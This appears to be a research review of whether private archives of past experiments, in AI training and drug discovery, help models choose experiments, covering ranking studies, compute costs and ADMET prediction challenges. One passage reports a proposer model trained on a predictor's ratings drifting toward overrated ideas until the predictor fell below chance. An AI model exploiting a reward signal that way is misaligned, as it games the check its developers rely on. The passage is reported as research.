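Naef and Bronstein argue that collections of biological data grew as a by-product of research, so they are poorly standardised, limited in size and biased towards whatever researchers were studying. Of 11,016 high-quality structures of proteins bound to small molecules, covering more than 500 protein families, over 45% came from ten families. This concentration suits a chemist studying one drug target in depth, but a model probably learns more from many different targets. Published collections also lack negative results.

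The last objection doesn't apply to a company's own files, which include its failures. The other objections still apply, because the company has mostly tested what its past projects needed, often with assays it has since replaced.

There is some evidence that records can transfer to a new setting. Wang and colleagues gave a language model 244 records before it chose 24 experiments over eight rounds. Records from the same training setup raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, compared with starting with none. Records from four other setups raised it by 11.6%. Old records can therefore stay useful after a recipe changes, but an outsider with somebody else's records could also get almost three-quarters of the benefit, at least in this test on one small language model.

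### Data made for models

Naef and Bronstein mainly propose generating what they call black-box data instead of relying on inherited archives. While a traditional assay produces a clean number that a biologist can interpret, a black-box assay produces huge numbers of cheap, noisy or indirect readings that may mean nothing until an algorithm processes them. Machine learning tolerates a lot of noise if there is enough signal. In one experiment they cite, a model that reads handwritten digits was still over 90% accurate when its training set had 100 wrong labels for every right one.

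Their clearest example is a method for measuring how stable proteins are, developed by the Rocklin lab:

1. Researchers make a large pool of proteins, each attached to a piece of DNA that identifies it.
2. They add an enzyme that cuts proteins, at a series of increasing doses. Stable, tightly folded proteins survive higher doses.
3. They wash away the proteins that the enzyme has cut and sequence the DNA attached to the rest.
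4. For each protein, software works out the dose at which its DNA count drops and converts that into a measure of stability.

A single DNA count is useless, but the method has produced more than 776,000 stability measurements. Microsoft Research used them to train BioEmu, a model that predicts the range of shapes a protein takes.

To predict which protein fragments clump together, another team made 100,000 random fragments and put them in yeast engineered to grow without a certain nutrient only if the fragment clumped. The team then measured which yeast multiplied. A model trained on the results beat every existing predictor, all of which had learned from smaller datasets chosen by people. This is direct evidence that new data can beat inherited data, at least for one property.

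The approach can also remove slow steps from chemistry. Chemists usually purify a new compound before testing it. In one project, researchers tested 957 unpurified mixtures and found 22 that bound to their target protein. A simple model fitted to those 22 then identified 26 binders that the test had missed.

If Naef and Bronstein are right, a newcomer with a good assay could overtake a company with decades of records. They have a financial interest in this argument, since both hold equity in Proxima Bio, whose data platform they praise in the paper. New data can also be private, and power might then move to whoever runs the best new assay. Established companies can run such assays too, and they would still have their old archives.

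Old records can also make new ones more useful. One team tried to predict the toxicity of 1,085 compounds from microscope images of human liver cells, which are fast and cheap to produce. The team measured some signs of toxicity itself, but it took 412 of the measures it tried to predict from ToxCast, an earlier screening effort. Without those results, it would have had to run many more tests. Naef and Bronstein themselves write that small, clean datasets remain necessary for checking and refining models. A private set of reliable measurements could therefore become more valuable as cheap data become common, especially if it covers results in animals or patients.

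### General models and simulation

A good general model might choose experiments well without private records of past experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight new machine-learning problems with no published solutions. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent programmed and ran it on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem in the same way, and the best attempt became the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as that baseline to reach the same score, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

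If recent gains continue, general models may improve faster than a company can add to its archive. But the problems used to measure those gains gave quick feedback, so a model could learn from its own experiments as it went. Past records matter more when each experiment takes months. Progress has also been much slower when measured by final scores alone, without accounting for the computing used to reach them. Those scores have doubled about every 14.6 months.

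Wang and colleagues found that records could matter more than the choice of model. On one small language model's training setup, the weakest of 13 models ranked experiments better with records than the strongest did without them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose and rank 415 experiments based on seven language-processing papers. The experiments they ranked first were better than a random pick, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment the model had written down.

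General models do worse still at predicting laboratory experiments. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen combinations of AI model and settings up to eight hours to rank the outcomes of real experiments. The models could search the web and run simulations, but not look up the answers. On 100 tasks from published papers, their average rank correlations ranged from 0.227 to 0.478. Under the formula for expected gain, a correlation of 0.478 gives about half the gain of a perfect ranking. The researchers chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, so the scores may be lower than they would be on typical experiments. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, twelve of the thirteen combinations did better than chance, so most can make useful predictions even when there are no published results to look up.

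Simulation and extra computing didn't help much. Setting one model to its maximum effort made it run almost five times as long without raising its score. The AI agents' unsuccessful simulations typically calculated something convenient that didn't determine the result. The agents' rankings also agreed with one another (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33). Companies that rely on the same general models may therefore choose the same experiments and make the same mistakes. Private records would then be one of the few ways to do better than competitors. Specialised simulations such as Schrödinger's might still help, but Tu and colleagues did not test them.

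### Buying the answers with compute

In AI research, a rival with enough chips may not need an archive because it can run the experiments itself. In the earlier example, a laboratory whose ranking model had $r = 0.7$ could expect 1.24 standard deviations from the top-ranked of sixteen candidates. A rival with no ranking model could run six candidates picked at random and expect 1.27 standard deviations from the best of them. If the measurements are clean, the rival can therefore match the laboratory by using six times as much compute.

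The rival could also rebuild the archive. Wang and colleagues' full set of 2,653 records took 171,862 H100 hours to produce, or about $516,000 at $3 an hour. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but the models were small, and repeating experiments at the scale of the largest models would cost far more.

A company with little compute may gain little from the records alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying a leader's methods is unlikely to close a gap that large, because the leader can copy its rivals too, and because even a company that learned a method immediately might need three months to train a model with it. Records of past experiments would have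 the same limitation, since a company that knows the best method still needs enough compute to use it.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the partial exception. It lets a rival benefit from the leader's experiments without seeing the records. The essay tentatively estimates that distillation can make training several times more efficient, though not enough to fully close a tenfold gap. But a leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best models private.

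Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, estimates that access to an AI company's private information is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Staff he asked at AI companies gave similar answers. He notes that openly released models are not far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data. His estimate is about information useful for making AI safe, so it is only indirect evidence of the commercial value of training logs. He expects the gap to widen if one company's AI systems speed up its own research and it no longer feels pressure to release new models quickly.

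The idea that compute can replace records has several problems. The companies with the most compute also run the most experiments, so they usually have the largest archives. Time is also harder to get than chips. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. In drug discovery, extra chips cannot replace tests on cells or animals.

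More compute doesn't guarantee better results either. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI agents on research tasks, found only a weak correlation, at most 0.22 in either direction, between the GPU-hours an agent used and its score. But struggling agents may have used more compute, so this doesn't show what a larger budget would achieve.

Epoch AI's evidence can also support the case that the advantage is large. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying doesn't spare them the cost of research. But most of what they can copy is what worked. A full archive would also include what failed, and might save them much of the compute they use on experiments.

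### Questions that evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few things that researchers could measure:

1. **Does a ranking model keep improving as its archive grows?** The owner of a large archive could train the same model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million records, then test each version on later experiments. If accuracy levels off early, a modest archive is enough.
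2. **How quickly do records lose their value?** A company could rank this year's experiments using only records that are at least one, three or five years old, and compare the results with a model that uses everything.
3. **Can new data match an inherited archive at a price newcomers can afford?** One team would get the archive and another a fixed budget for new assays. Both would then predict the same unpublished experiments, including some on targets that neither had studied.
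4. **How much does an archive add to the best general model, and is the amount shrinking?** Testing each new model with and without the same private records would answer this. A steady benefit over several generations would be strong evidence that general models are not a substitute.
5. **What would it cost a rival to reach the same accuracy by running its own experiments?** The answer should include the time it takes as well as the money, and will probably be very different for AI training and drug discovery.
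6. **Do companies with larger archives pull ahead of others with similar budgets?** If they don't find successful candidates more often or at lower cost, the feedback loop is weak, however accurate their models are.

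## Do past results help choose AI research experiments?

AI research is the easiest field in which to test whether an archive improves a ranking of proposed experiments. Software runs the experiments and logs the results, so researchers can easily hide the outcome of a past run, ask a model to predict it and check the answer. Several teams ran such tests in 2025 and 2026. Past results helped in most of them, sometimes a great deal, but the benefit depended on where the records came from, how old they were and how the model used them.

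### Records from the same setting

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, ran the most direct test. Their 2,653 records cover nine research settings. Six involve pretraining (training a model from scratch), two involve post-training (improving a pretrained model) and one involves making inference (running a finished model) faster.

In five of the settings, the team hid between 98 and 160 experiments and asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from each. Without records, its rankings had a mean correlation of 0.506 with the real results. When the prompt included records of other experiments from the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.774. According to the formula for expected gain, this increases the expected gain from the top-ranked candidate by about 50%.

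| Setting | Records in the prompt | Cost of those records | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records | Cut in regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | $17,000 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 75% |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | $116,000 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 85% |
| Post-training for mathematics | 180 | $20,000 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 40% |
| Post-training for coding | 34 | $42,000 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 62% |
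| Inference speed | 457 | $22,000 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 30% |

Regret here is measured for picking three of sixteen candidates. Costs assume $3 an hour and the average run length in each setting. The diffusion records cost more than the $68,000 estimated earlier because that estimate assumed runs of typical length, while diffusion runs averaged 72 hours. Coding runs took about 407 hours each, so 34 coding records cost more than 457 inference-speed records.

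More reasoning did not make up for missing records. On OLMo3-100M, increasing the model's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. The comparison of 13 models mentioned earlier used only this setting, and their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them.

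Claude Opus 5 also used the records to rank experiments more accurately than ridge regression or a nearest-neighbour predictor in all five settings. The nearest-neighbour predictor forecasts an experiment's gain as the median gain of the most similar past experiments. On inference speed, however, it had lower regret than Claude, meaning it was better at finding the top few experiments even though its overall ranking was less accurate.

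These numbers probably overstate somewhat how useful an archive would be to a working laboratory. The hidden experiments and the records came from the same pool, and every gain was measured against the same unchanged recipe. A working laboratory would be predicting the results of ideas less like its old ones, on a recipe that keeps changing.

The advantage of past records also looked smaller when the model could learn from its own results. In the eight-round test described earlier, records from the same setting raised the best gain by only 15.8%, and the model that started without records had 24 results of its own by the end.

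### Records from other settings

An AI company that changes its model every few months needs to know whether old records still apply. Wang and colleagues tested this on five pretraining settings. For each one, they asked Claude Opus 5 to rank 71 changes, giving it 244 records from the other four settings. With the records, the mean correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and regret fell by about half.

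The benefit was uneven. Records from other models cut regret by 78% on Qwen3, a small model based on Alibaba's open design, but did not reduce it on Marin, another open model. In two of the five settings, the gain in rank correlation was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Records from elsewhere can mislead, as the Muon change to Nanochat described earlier shows. The nearest-neighbour predictor forecast an improvement, but Claude Opus 5, with no records, predicted that the change would worsen the result by 0.035 bits per byte, almost exactly what was measured. This was presumably because it had a description of Nanochat's recipe, which already used Muon. Over all 71 changes, the nearest-neighbour predictor ranked Nanochat's experiments slightly worse than chance (−0.17). The language model scored 0.57 without records and 0.71 with records from elsewhere. Someone who obtains another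 laboratory's archive therefore needs a model that can work out how the two recipes differ.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first paper, found much less benefit from transferring records between model families. Its test required models to propose changes, which is harder than ranking a list. Without records, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol proposed changes that improved a Qwen3 recipe by an average of 0.020 bits per byte. With records from other model families in the prompt, the average was 0.022. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, did no better with the records.

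### Learning from published results

Past results can come from published papers as well as companies' logs. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas that a conference paper had compared, and labelled each pair with the idea that won on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (adjusted its weights) on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one idea that appeared after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy at picking the winner from about 52% to 77%.

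The researchers describe the untuned model as no better than guessing. That is slightly harsh, because they counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it again when they swapped the order of the two ideas, and random guessing would pass that test a quarter of the time.

Papers usually report that their own method performed better, so a model might score well just by spotting the newer idea. The team found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had performed better. The comparison with people is weaker evidence. On 45 pairs from language processing, the system chose correctly 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five experts 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. On 35 ideas with unpublished results, the system scored 63.6%, well below 77%, though the set is small.

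The same 6,000 pairs improved the older GPT-3.5 only slightly, from 45% to 54%. Records seem to help most when the model's training already included enough recent research for it to use them.

The number of past records also matters. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 300 past proposals, its new proposals got worse. But Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built more than 10,000 training pairs from the public leaderboards of the website Papers with Code for *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of an open model with only 8 billion parameters from 20% to 77% under the same strict scoring, compared with 61% for GPT-5. A few hundred records may therefore be enough to put in a prompt but too few to fine-tune on.

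The small model learned mostly about language processing, the field the leaderboards covered. On leaderboards from other fields, its best versions scored 46% to 49%, about the same as GPT-5. Mule and colleagues collected their data shortly before Papers with Code shut down, so anyone who wants to repeat the work now depends on copies that other people kept.

### How much the newest models know already

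General models have improved since Wen and colleagues' test, which could make records less valuable. Bansal and colleagues tested how well five leading models could predict results without records. Three of the models proposed 288 ideas for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning contest site, and the researchers ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 made the best predictions, with an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning that its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. It got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas.

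The models were poor at predicting how much an idea would change the score. When the change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's was 0.02 for classifying leaves.

An $R^2$ of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.7, close to what Claude Opus 5 reached on Wang and colleagues' experiments when it had the records. This doesn't show that the newer model can do as well without records. Kaggle competitions have public leaderboards and years of public discussion, and a model has probably read much of it, so in a sense it already has an archive of those tasks. Nobody has published a test of the newest models on Wang and colleagues' experiments with and without the records.

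Bansal and colleagues also had two models implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two scores differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the other eight were vague ideas, such as adding unspecified extra data, or had a run that failed in one version. This suggests that results in a bought or copied archive usually hold when someone else writes the code.

### Choosing well as the history grows

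*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a research agent makes better choices when it can consult its own past runs. The agent, built at Meta, normally writes one new program at a time, runs it and builds on the best so far. In the version tested, it writes fifteen candidates and runs only the winner of a knockout tournament. A language model compares the candidates in the tournament, with earlier programs and their scores in view.

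The test of the ranking model covered 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one H200 chip per task and ten repeats. With the model, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result, and the agent reached its old final score in about 15 hours. Running all fifteen candidates every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, ignoring the extra compute, so the predictions captured about two-fifths of the possible gain. The effect on any single run was modest. A run with the model beat a run without it about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 50%.

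A second version ran pilot experiments of up to five minutes before choosing, and scored 0.729. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from Meta's earlier runs, these short pilots identified the better program 78.5% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for three leading models that only read the code and the history. If a five-minute test is informative, it seems to be more useful than the archive. Records should matter more when small tests poorly predict the full experiment's results, as may happen with very large models.

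Foster and colleagues found that showing the model more history consistently improved its choices. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding found that the benefit depends on which history the model sees. They tested judge models on 366 pairs of proposed code changes from the public logs of an automated research system. Without any history, the judges were right 82.8% of the time early in a project, but 56.9% of the time once three or more changes had succeeded. The judges also gave a verdict more often at that later stage, on 85% of pairs instead of 76%.

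Part of this drop may reflect harder decisions, since 70% of changes in the logs helped in the first two rounds and 43% helped from the sixth round on. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because giving the judges records of past attempts restored most of the accuracy. The full history raised late accuracy to 70.8%, and only the few most similar past attempts raised it to 83.5%.

The same experiment shows that negative results are useful. Late accuracy fell from 83.5% to 78.9% when Ji and Ding removed the failures from that short list, and to 76.1% when they removed the successes. The judges did slightly worse when the log also explained why each failure had happened than when it recorded only what someone changed and whether it worked.

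In live runs of 100 experiments on Nanochat, the ordinary loop improved the model by 7.1%. Choosing among several proposals raised that to 8.4%, and adding the memory of similar attempts raised it to 10.7%.

Wang and colleagues put hundreds of records in a prompt without this trouble. Their experiments all started from the same recipe, whereas in *Rehearse* each success changed the recipe for the next attempt. That may be why a full history helped in their study and partly confused the judges in *Rehearse*, though the models also differed.

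Past results can become a worse guide to new experiments when a laboratory uses them to train a model that proposes experiments. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose better experiments, rewarding it according to the gains that GPT-6 Sol predicted from 100 past records. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end it was right 37% of the time, worse than chance, because Qwen's proposals had shifted towards ideas that GPT-6 Sol overrated, such as an optimizer change for Nanochat that hurt performance. The share of training proposals about Nanochat rose from 30% to 79% as training rewarded these overrated ideas.

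The remedy was to periodically run some of the most highly rated proposals and add the results to the records. Accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%. With 200 runs in total, half of them chosen this way, the proposer's average gain was 0.017 bits per byte. With 200 records collected without regard to what the proposer was doing, the gain was 0.015. GPT-6 Sol, with 300 records in its prompt, reached only 0.006. So an archive that nobody adds to can become harmful, and a rival that spends its money on well-chosen new runs may not need a bigger archive.

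### What public logs already offer

Newcomers to AI research can draw on past experiments because some open projects publish their logs. For *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 682 public training runs, showed models the first fifth of each and asked them to predict the rest. For runs that track loss, the error that training tries to reduce, adding related runs to the prompt cut the models' mistakes by 39%. An open model with 9 billion parameters, trained on public logs, matched the best commercial model on these runs. It did worse on reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model earns rewards and the curves are much noisier.

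Poorly kept logs were far less useful. On runs that individual users had uploaded with few measurements, every method lost most of its skill, and none could reliably spot runs that would fail.

Numerical records alone can be enough for narrower questions. In *Meta Models* (2026), Li and Liu used Delphi, a public archive of 3,737 runs, with TabPFN, an off-the-shelf model for tables of data. They had the model rank combinations of optimizer settings under training conditions that it had no records for. The mean rank correlation was 0.967, higher than anything in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the problem was easier because every run varied the same ten numbers and none tried a new idea. For tuning settings, a private archive may add little to a good public sweep.

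*MLE-World* (2026) gives some evidence that past results can help. Its model learned from records of past machine-learning programs and predicted outcomes better than methods that copied the outcome of the most similar program on record.

### The cost of rebuilding an archive

Rebuilding Wang and colleagues' full archive, which took 171,862 H100 hours, would cost about $340,000 at $2 an hour or $516,000 at $3. A company with a thousand H100s could do it in about a week by running the experiments in parallel. Cloud prices can be much higher. Lin and colleagues priced an hour on Nvidia's newer B200 chip at $14.21. At that rate, the same number of hours would cost about $2.4 million, although the faster chip would need fewer hours.

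A rival interested in one model would need far less. The 320 records that raised the rank correlation on OLMo3-100M from 0.62 to 0.90 cost about $17,000. At this scale, keeping an archive secret probably wouldn't hold back a funded competitor for long.

Experiments on larger models cost much more. Lin and colleagues report that training a model of 486 million parameters on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 B200 hours. If compute grows in proportion to parameters times tokens, a run with 23 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens would take about 2.1 million hours. That would cost about $6 million at $3 an hour, or $30 million at Lin and colleagues' price. Three hundred such runs would cost between about $2 billion and $9 billion.

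This is a crude estimate, and no company would run 300 experiments at that size. Developers normally try ideas on small models and scale up the few that work. The part of a frontier company's archive that is hard to copy is probably its record of which small-scale results also held at full size.

Li and Liu's forecast of a large public run suggests that training records are valuable. The Marin Hero Run is an open project to train a model with about 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Li and Liu used TabPFN to predict the run's loss before most of it had happened. With only records from four smaller runs, their forecast had an average error of 0.079, worse than the 0.058 of the project's own scaling law. Adding five early measurements from the large run reduced the error to 0.022. The forecast had held up for the 14 checkpoints available by late September, when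 the run was about 15% complete.

Marin publishes its log, so anyone can use it. A company that trains models privately would have similar records of all its large runs, while outsiders would have only Marin's log and a few others like it.

### What AI companies do with their logs

At least one large developer has reused its logs in this way. Foster and colleagues built the set of 1,000 pairs from Meta's previous agent runs on 40 unreleased tasks. They used it to decide how many candidates their ranking model should compare and how much history it should see. Those runs were on benchmark tasks, though, and the paper gives no evidence that Meta uses training logs to plan its flagship models. Amazon's researchers instead ran new experiments on public models to build their archive.

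Frontier companies show little sign so far of letting AI agents decide what to work on. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. A researcher could still get much of the same benefit by asking a model to rank ideas against the company's logs and then making the decision personally.

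Someone has probably tried this already, since the companies own the records and scoring sixteen candidates costs a few dollars. In practice, though, old logs may lack the exact code or starting recipe, and the results in *Rehearse* suggest that putting everything into a prompt is a poor way to use them. Zhao and colleagues recommend logging research agents' runs densely and storing them with their settings, code and lineage (which earlier run each one grew out of). A company that did this from the start could have a much more useful archive than one that ran more experiments but kept worse notes.

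The size of the advantage is unknown. None of these studies used a frontier company's private training logs, and Wang and colleagues ran their pretraining experiments on models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Experienced staff also remember much of what failed, so an archive may help a company's own researchers less than it would help outsiders.

Wang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that better prediction could "concentrate advantages among organizations with large experimental archives." They plan to release their own records after checking them for licensing and security problems. This would give everyone access to their half-million-dollar archive, but frontier-scale archives would stay with the organizations that hold them.

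## What drug companies' private screening data add

Drug companies have spent decades building their archives. Each record required a physical compound and a laboratory test, so a rival can't rebuild an archive with a week of rented computing. Private records should therefore matter more here than in AI research. Two public competitions in 2025 and 2026 offer a partial test, because teams with and without private archives had to predict the same unpublished results.

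### From a screening library to an archive

A large company's screening library can hold more than a million compounds. In the first round of tests, called high-throughput screening, robots mix a tiny amount of each compound with the target protein, usually at a single concentration, and measure whether the protein's activity changes. The readings are cheap but imprecise. If a company tests a million compounds that have no effect on the protein and treats any reading more than three standard deviations above average as a hit, it will still get about 1,350 hits by chance.

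Chemists therefore retest the hits at several concentrations to measure the IC50. They discard compounds that interfere with the test or act on many unrelated proteins. In the next stage, called lead optimization, they make and test close variants of the best remaining compounds. ADMET tests measure how the body would absorb, distribute, break down and excrete a compound, and whether it is toxic. According to Polaris, a platform that hosts drug-discovery benchmarks, these tests come in the middle of the sequence and can decide whether a candidate succeeds or fails. For some compounds, chemists also determine a crystal structure, which shows how the compound sits in the protein.

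The resulting archive has one rough measurement for most compounds and many careful ones for a small minority. The rough measurements can help a model rank the kinds of molecule to try against a new protein, while the careful ones are more useful for choosing the next variant of a molecule.

### What outsiders can see

Companies mostly publish the results that support a paper or a patent, and many of these end up in ChEMBL. PubChem, which the US National Institutes of Health runs, accepts deposits directly, including bulk screens from academic centers. Companies usually keep their own bulk screens private, along with most of their ADMET results.

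The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of protein structures, holds more than 240,000 of them, but only about 10,600 (4.4%) contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Apheris sells software for training models on private data, so it has a reason to stress how little is public. Only about 3,000 of the 10,600 are recent enough that they were not used to train AlphaFold 3, a co-folding model, which predicts the joint three-dimensional structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it.

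Public data on a single protein can be very sparse. PXR is a human protein that can cause dangerous drug interactions when a medicine activates it. OpenADMET, an open-science project, recently solved 184 structures of compounds bound to PXR, roughly tripling the public total. Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *OpenADMET update* (2026) reports that the project has also produced nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds, the world's largest public ADMET datasets.

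| Collection | Access | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | Public | More than 17 million test results (January 2021) |
| Protein Data Bank | Public | More than 240,000 structures, about 10,600 with a drug |
| OpenADMET | Public | Nearly 150,000 measurements on more than 30,000 compounds |
| Merck, records used in one competition | Private | About 700,000 compounds |
| EMD Serono, ADME records used in one competition | Private | About 400,000 measurements on 80,000 compounds |
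| Five drug companies, structures used in one joint project | Private | More than 20,000 structures |

The private figures cover only the data that companies chose to use in particular projects, so their full archives are probably larger. EMD Serono is the North American drug business of Germany's Merck KGaA, which is separate from the American Merck. ADME tests measure how a drug is absorbed, distributed, metabolized and excreted, and ADMET adds toxicity tests.

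### The Polaris antiviral challenge

In a blind challenge, the organizers hold back unpublished measurements, so no model can have trained on the answers. Polaris hosted one in 2025 with ASAP Discovery, a consortium that develops antiviral drugs and normally publishes its data. Polaris' *antiviral-admet-2025* explains that ASAP was withholding one batch of results because it was preparing a patent disclosure for two coronavirus drug programs, and that this batch became the test. Health Tech World's *Global AI challenge tests Covid drug discovery* (2025) reports that 66 teams took part across all parts of the challenge.

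The ADMET part had 39 entrants and covered five properties: how quickly human liver enzymes break a compound down, how quickly mouse liver enzymes do, how easily the compound crosses a layer of cells, how well it dissolves, and its LogD, which measures how it divides between an oily liquid and water.

Inductive Bio, a start-up that specializes in ADMET prediction, won the Polaris challenge, according to Drug Target Review's *Fixing drug discovery's most persistent problem with AI*. It used proprietary data. The runner-up used none, according to *ChemProp multi-task models for predicting ADME properties in the Polaris challenge* (2025). That team carefully cleaned public datasets covering more than 55 prediction tasks and trained one model on all of them. It released the cleaned data and the scripts so later entrants could build on them.

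*Descriptor-First Approach for ADMET Prediction in the PolarisHub Antiviral Challenge* describes the third-place entry, which fed the outputs of a commercial software package into general-purpose models for tables of data.

So a team with only public data can rank near the top. The ranking doesn't show how much Inductive Bio's private data helped, because its model and training methods also differed from the runner-up's.

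### The ExpansionRx–OpenADMET challenge

OpenADMET and the drug developer Expansion Therapeutics ran a larger challenge from October 2025 to January 2026. Expansion released more than 25,000 measurements on over 7,000 compounds from its own projects. Entrants trained models on the earlier compounds and predicted nine properties of the later ones, much as a company would when deciding which compounds to make next. OpenADMET reports more than 370 participants and 4,000 submissions.

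Inductive Bio won again. Merck, with its 700,000 compounds, came second or third, depending on the account, and the London start-up deepmirror came fourth. Beyang Therapeutics, a small company that finished eleventh, says it trained only on the challenge data and public LogD records. It also reports that 18 of the top 20 teams used Chemprop, an open-source neural network, which fits Ramy Farid's argument that algorithms no longer set companies apart. But Merck finished only eight or nine places above Beyang, a small gap if nearly everyone had the same algorithm and Merck had far more data.

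The size of Merck's archive was also a problem in training. Its team trained one model on 40 properties at once. In outline, the model minimised

$$\sum_{e}\sum_{i} u_e\, v_i\, \left|y_{ie} - \hat{y}_{ie}\right| ,$$

where $y_{ie}$ is the measured value of property $e$ for compound $i$, $\hat{y}_{ie}$ is the prediction, and $u_e$ and $v_i$ are weights that the team chose. Merck's training set had about 2,000 of Expansion's compounds. With equal weights, they would have made up only 0.3% of the compounds in the sum, and the model would have learned almost entirely from Merck's chemistry. To give the two groups equal influence, each Expansion compound would have needed about 350 times the weight of a Merck one. The team did give Expansion's compounds more weight, though it set the values by trial instead of a systematic search.

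In Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026), adding Merck's records to the challenge's training data improved predictions of solubility and of efflux, which measures how strongly cells pump a compound back out. But it worsened predictions of LogD and of permeability, which measures how easily a compound crosses a layer of Caco-2 cells, used as a stand-in for the gut wall.

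Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying a Focused Modeling Strategy in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026) reports that two start-ups ran similar comparisons. After the competition, Inductive Bio retrained its models without any outside data, and their errors rose on every property.

| Property | Merck, adding its own records | deepmirror, adding outside records | Inductive Bio, adding outside records |
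|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | Better | Slightly better | Better |
| LogD | Worse | Better with each added source | Better |
| Caco-2 efflux | Better | – | Better |
| Caco-2 permeability | Worse | – | Better |
| Mouse plasma protein binding | – | Best model used none | Better |

A dash means the webinar summaries give no result. The start-ups' outside records mixed public data with private data from partners, so only Merck's column shows the effect of a company's own archive alone. The summaries don't give the size of most of these effects.

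### Why more records can make predictions worse

One reason is that companies measure the same property differently. Merck's team suspected that the two companies had used different methods for LogD. The older method is to shake the compound in a flask of oil and water and measure how much ends up in each.

Such a difference doesn't always affect ranking. If one laboratory's LogD values are 0.5 higher than another's for every compound, a model trained on them will be wrong by 0.5 when tested against the other laboratory's measurements, but will still put the compounds in the right order. The challenge scored entries by their average error, which penalises such a shift heavily. Merck and EMD Serono noted that the right order is often what a chemist needs, so the challenge may exaggerate how much mismatched records would harm a company choosing which compounds to make.

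Merck's other LogD result needs similar care. Its internal models had an $R^2$ of about 0.9 on Merck's own later compounds and only about 0.75 on Expansion's, where

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the measured values}} .$$

This drop in $R^2$ may overstate the loss of accuracy, because $R^2$ also falls when the compounds are more alike. If Expansion's LogD values had 40% of the variance of Merck's, identical errors would give an $R^2$ of 0.75. Adding Merck's records made the predictions worse, which is better evidence of a mismatch.

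deepmirror's approach may explain why its LogD predictions improved. It gave its model a separate output for each data source, so the model could learn what the sources had in common without treating their numbers as interchangeable.

Even one company's records can be inconsistent. Inductive Bio noticed that many of the first 1,800 or so compounds had solubility readings between 50 and 100 micromolar, while later ones clustered near 300. It guessed that Expansion had first tested compounds only up to about 100 micromolar and later raised the limit to 300. If so, a very soluble compound tested early would look only moderately soluble. The team replaced the suspicious readings with 250, and its error on the final test fell. deepmirror found the same pattern and dropped the affected compounds, which also helped. Inductive Bio had to guess because the archive did not record the highest concentration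 in each test.

Some records also cover the wrong chemistry for the task. EMD Serono found that its own compounds were more varied than the public ones but resembled Expansion's less closely. In predicting Caco-2 permeability, a model that Merck developed with Nvidia and trained without any Merck records beat the model that used Merck's archive.

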